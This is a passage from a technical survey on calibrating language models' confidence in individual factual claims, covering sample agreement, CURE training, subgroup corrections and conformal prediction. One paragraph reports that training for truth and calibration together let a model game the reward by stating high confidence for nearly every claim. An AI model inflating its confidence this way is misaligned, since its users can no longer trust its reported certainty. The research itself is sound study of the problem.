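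Since B can be any function, it could sort descriptions of the Tarnvik Bridge by whether they say it opened in 1904. A model is calibrated for this function if its samples give that year as often as reference descriptions do, which can differ from the chance that the year is right. For a short factual question, the reference text is normally the right answer, so matching it means being right, but a reference description may leave out the year. If 30% of such descriptions give the year, a perfectly calibrated model will give it in 30% of its samples, even if it never gets the year wrong.

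The share of samples that state a claim therefore depends both on whether the claim is true and on how often people mention it. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this difficulty by asking a separate question about each claim, since a reference answer to "When did the bridge open?" has to include a date. Nakkiran and colleagues tested only whole answers, so their experiments don't show whether base models are calibrated on these questions about single claims.

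*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) measured the calibration of claims directly for instruction-tuned models. The table shows its results averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. WildHallu is a set of subjects that came up in real conversations with chatbots.

| Confidence in a claim | Error, biographies | Error, LongFact | Error, WildHallu | AUROC, all three |
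|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all samples that support it | 0.115 | 0.077 | 0.111 | 0.815 |
| Share of samples that support it, ignoring silent ones | 0.404 | 0.125 | 0.232 | 0.635 |
| The model's own rating from 0 to 10 | 0.376 | 0.057 | 0.111 | 0.684 |

A calibration error of about 0.1 is moderate, and Bouchard and colleagues also rarely found claim scores with a lower error. Ignoring samples that didn't mention a claim made calibration much worse on biographies, probably because it gives full confidence to an invented detail that one other sample repeats. The theory gives no reason to expect the share of all samples that support a claim to come this close to the share of true claims. It may do so here because these models leave out invented details more often than true ones. On LongFact, the model's own ratings were better calibrated than the shares but worse at separating true claims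 from false ones.

In the study, calibration also looked better for whole responses than for claims. Averaging can hide errors in individual scores. If two claims each have a 70% chance of being true and receive confidence scores of 90% and 50%, both scores are off by 20 points, but their average is correct.

Abbasli and colleagues also used the share of samples that contain a claim, sometimes combined with another confidence score. On TruthfulQA, the share alone had calibration errors of 0.38 to 0.51 for three small models, probably because confidence was too low. The average error rate among accepted answers, taken over all possible thresholds, was at most 0.005 for these models, so nearly every answer must have counted as correct. Abbasli and colleagues instead attribute the poor results on this dataset to false claims that models make confidently.

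### CURE: training a model to state its confidence in each claim

Instead of comparing samples, CURE trains a model to write a confidence next to every claim. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, applied it to Llama 3.1 8B. The model first reasons about what it knows, including what it is unsure of, and then lists its claims with a number between 0 and 1 for each. Training has three stages:

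1. The model learns the format from examples. A larger model has corrected the confidences in these examples after a search for evidence, to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for unclear ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. Reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant, possible to check and consistent with the reasoning.
2. The model learns calibration through DPO. Each training pair contains the same claims twice, once with the model's own confidences and once with corrected ones, and the model learns to prefer the corrected version.
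3. Reinforcement learning rewards true claims. The reward affects only the tokens that state the claims, so it doesn't directly train the confidences.

In the third stage, each true claim adds 1 point to the score, and every claim, true or false, subtracts 0.6 points. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being true. A user can filter further by keeping only claims above a chosen confidence.

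Liu and Wang separated the second and third stages because training for truth and calibration together failed. As the model's claims improved, it could earn most of the reward by being confident about everything, and about 95% of its confidence scores rose above 0.9. Reinforcement learning also compares outputs with different claims, so differences in truth obscure differences in calibration. Using pairs of outputs with identical claims avoids this problem.

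On biographies, the share of true claims rose from 45.7% for the original model to 65.9%. On FactBench, a set of varied factual prompts, the share was 84.4%, compared with 77.1% for a rival method that uses reinforcement learning to improve accuracy.

The evidence for better calibration is weaker. On FactBench, the calibration error fell from 0.162 to 0.136 and the AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667, but on biographies the error rose from 0.124 to 0.189 and the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.691 to 0.676. Even the calibration stage did not reduce the error on FactBench (0.157 before, 0.159 after), though it improved the AUROC from 0.605 to 0.648.

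The Brier score leads to the same conclusion. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower is better. CURE scored 0.195 on FactBench, worse than the 0.132 it would have scored by giving every claim a confidence of 84.4%. Liu and Wang acknowledge that such a constant can do well on calibration measures without separating true claims from false ones, and they put more weight on AUROC. CURE's confidences are thus useful for choosing which claims to check, but a stated 0.9 doesn't reliably mean a 90% chance of being true. Stated confidences can also be coarse, and in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) they took only a handful of distinct values.

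### Correcting the scores for different groups

A program can use claims already labelled true or false to correct the scores without retraining the model. But a correction can be right on average and wrong for particular subjects. Suppose claims with 60% support are true 80% of the time in biographies of athletes and 60% of the time in biographies of politicians. If the two groups are equally large, an overall correction will give all these claims a confidence of 70%, which is 10 points too low for athletes and 10 points too high for politicians.

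Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, studied this problem using biographies of 8,541 people written by Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They grouped the people by attributes such as sex into 77 overlapping subgroups. One of their corrections adds a term for each subgroup to Platt scaling, so the same share of samples can lead to different confidences for people in different subgroups.

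The table gives results for Llama 2, with the share of samples that contain a claim as the starting score. Each figure is a typical gap between confidence and accuracy, calculated as the square root of the published average squared error.

| Correction | All claims | Worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 points | 65 points |
| Platt scaling | 1.5 points | 24 points |
| Platt scaling with subgroup terms | 1.2 points | 8 points |

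The uncorrected shares were far worse calibrated than those in *Atomic Calibration*. Both studies used small chat models and biographies, so the difference may come largely from how the software checks whether a sample contains a claim. A raw share of 60% can therefore correspond to different chances of being right in different studies. The subgroup terms helped the worst subgroup most. For all claims together, they improved the Brier score only from 0.152 to 0.143.

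### A guarantee for the whole output

Calibrated confidence in each claim doesn't directly give the chance that an entire biography is free of errors, because that also depends on whether errors occur together. Liu and Wu avoid this problem by using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to choose a threshold.

Suppose we have 99 labelled biographies and want a new one to be free of errors 90% of the time. For each labelled biography, the program finds the highest confidence of any false claim. It sorts these 99 values from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as the threshold. It then deletes every claim in the new biography with confidence at or below the threshold. If the new biography comes from the same population, the highest confidence among its false claims is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the other 99 values. At least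 90% of the time, it is at or below the threshold, so the program deletes all the false claims.

The method works with any score, calibrated or not, and doesn't require errors to be independent. But if the score is poor, the threshold has to be high, so few claims remain. A biography with no claims left also counts as free of errors.

The 90% applies to the whole population. In Liu and Wu's experiments, the standard method met its targets almost exactly across all biographies taken together, but in some settings it missed them within subgroups by an average of about 10 percentage points. Using subgroup information to choose the thresholds reduced these gaps, though not as much as it reduced the calibration errors.

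*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) aims for a guarantee that holds for each prompt. The method needs more labelled data because it uses separate sets to learn how the threshold should vary, to calibrate and to test. The study generated 300 long texts in each of eight categories, three times as many as the earlier work it follows.
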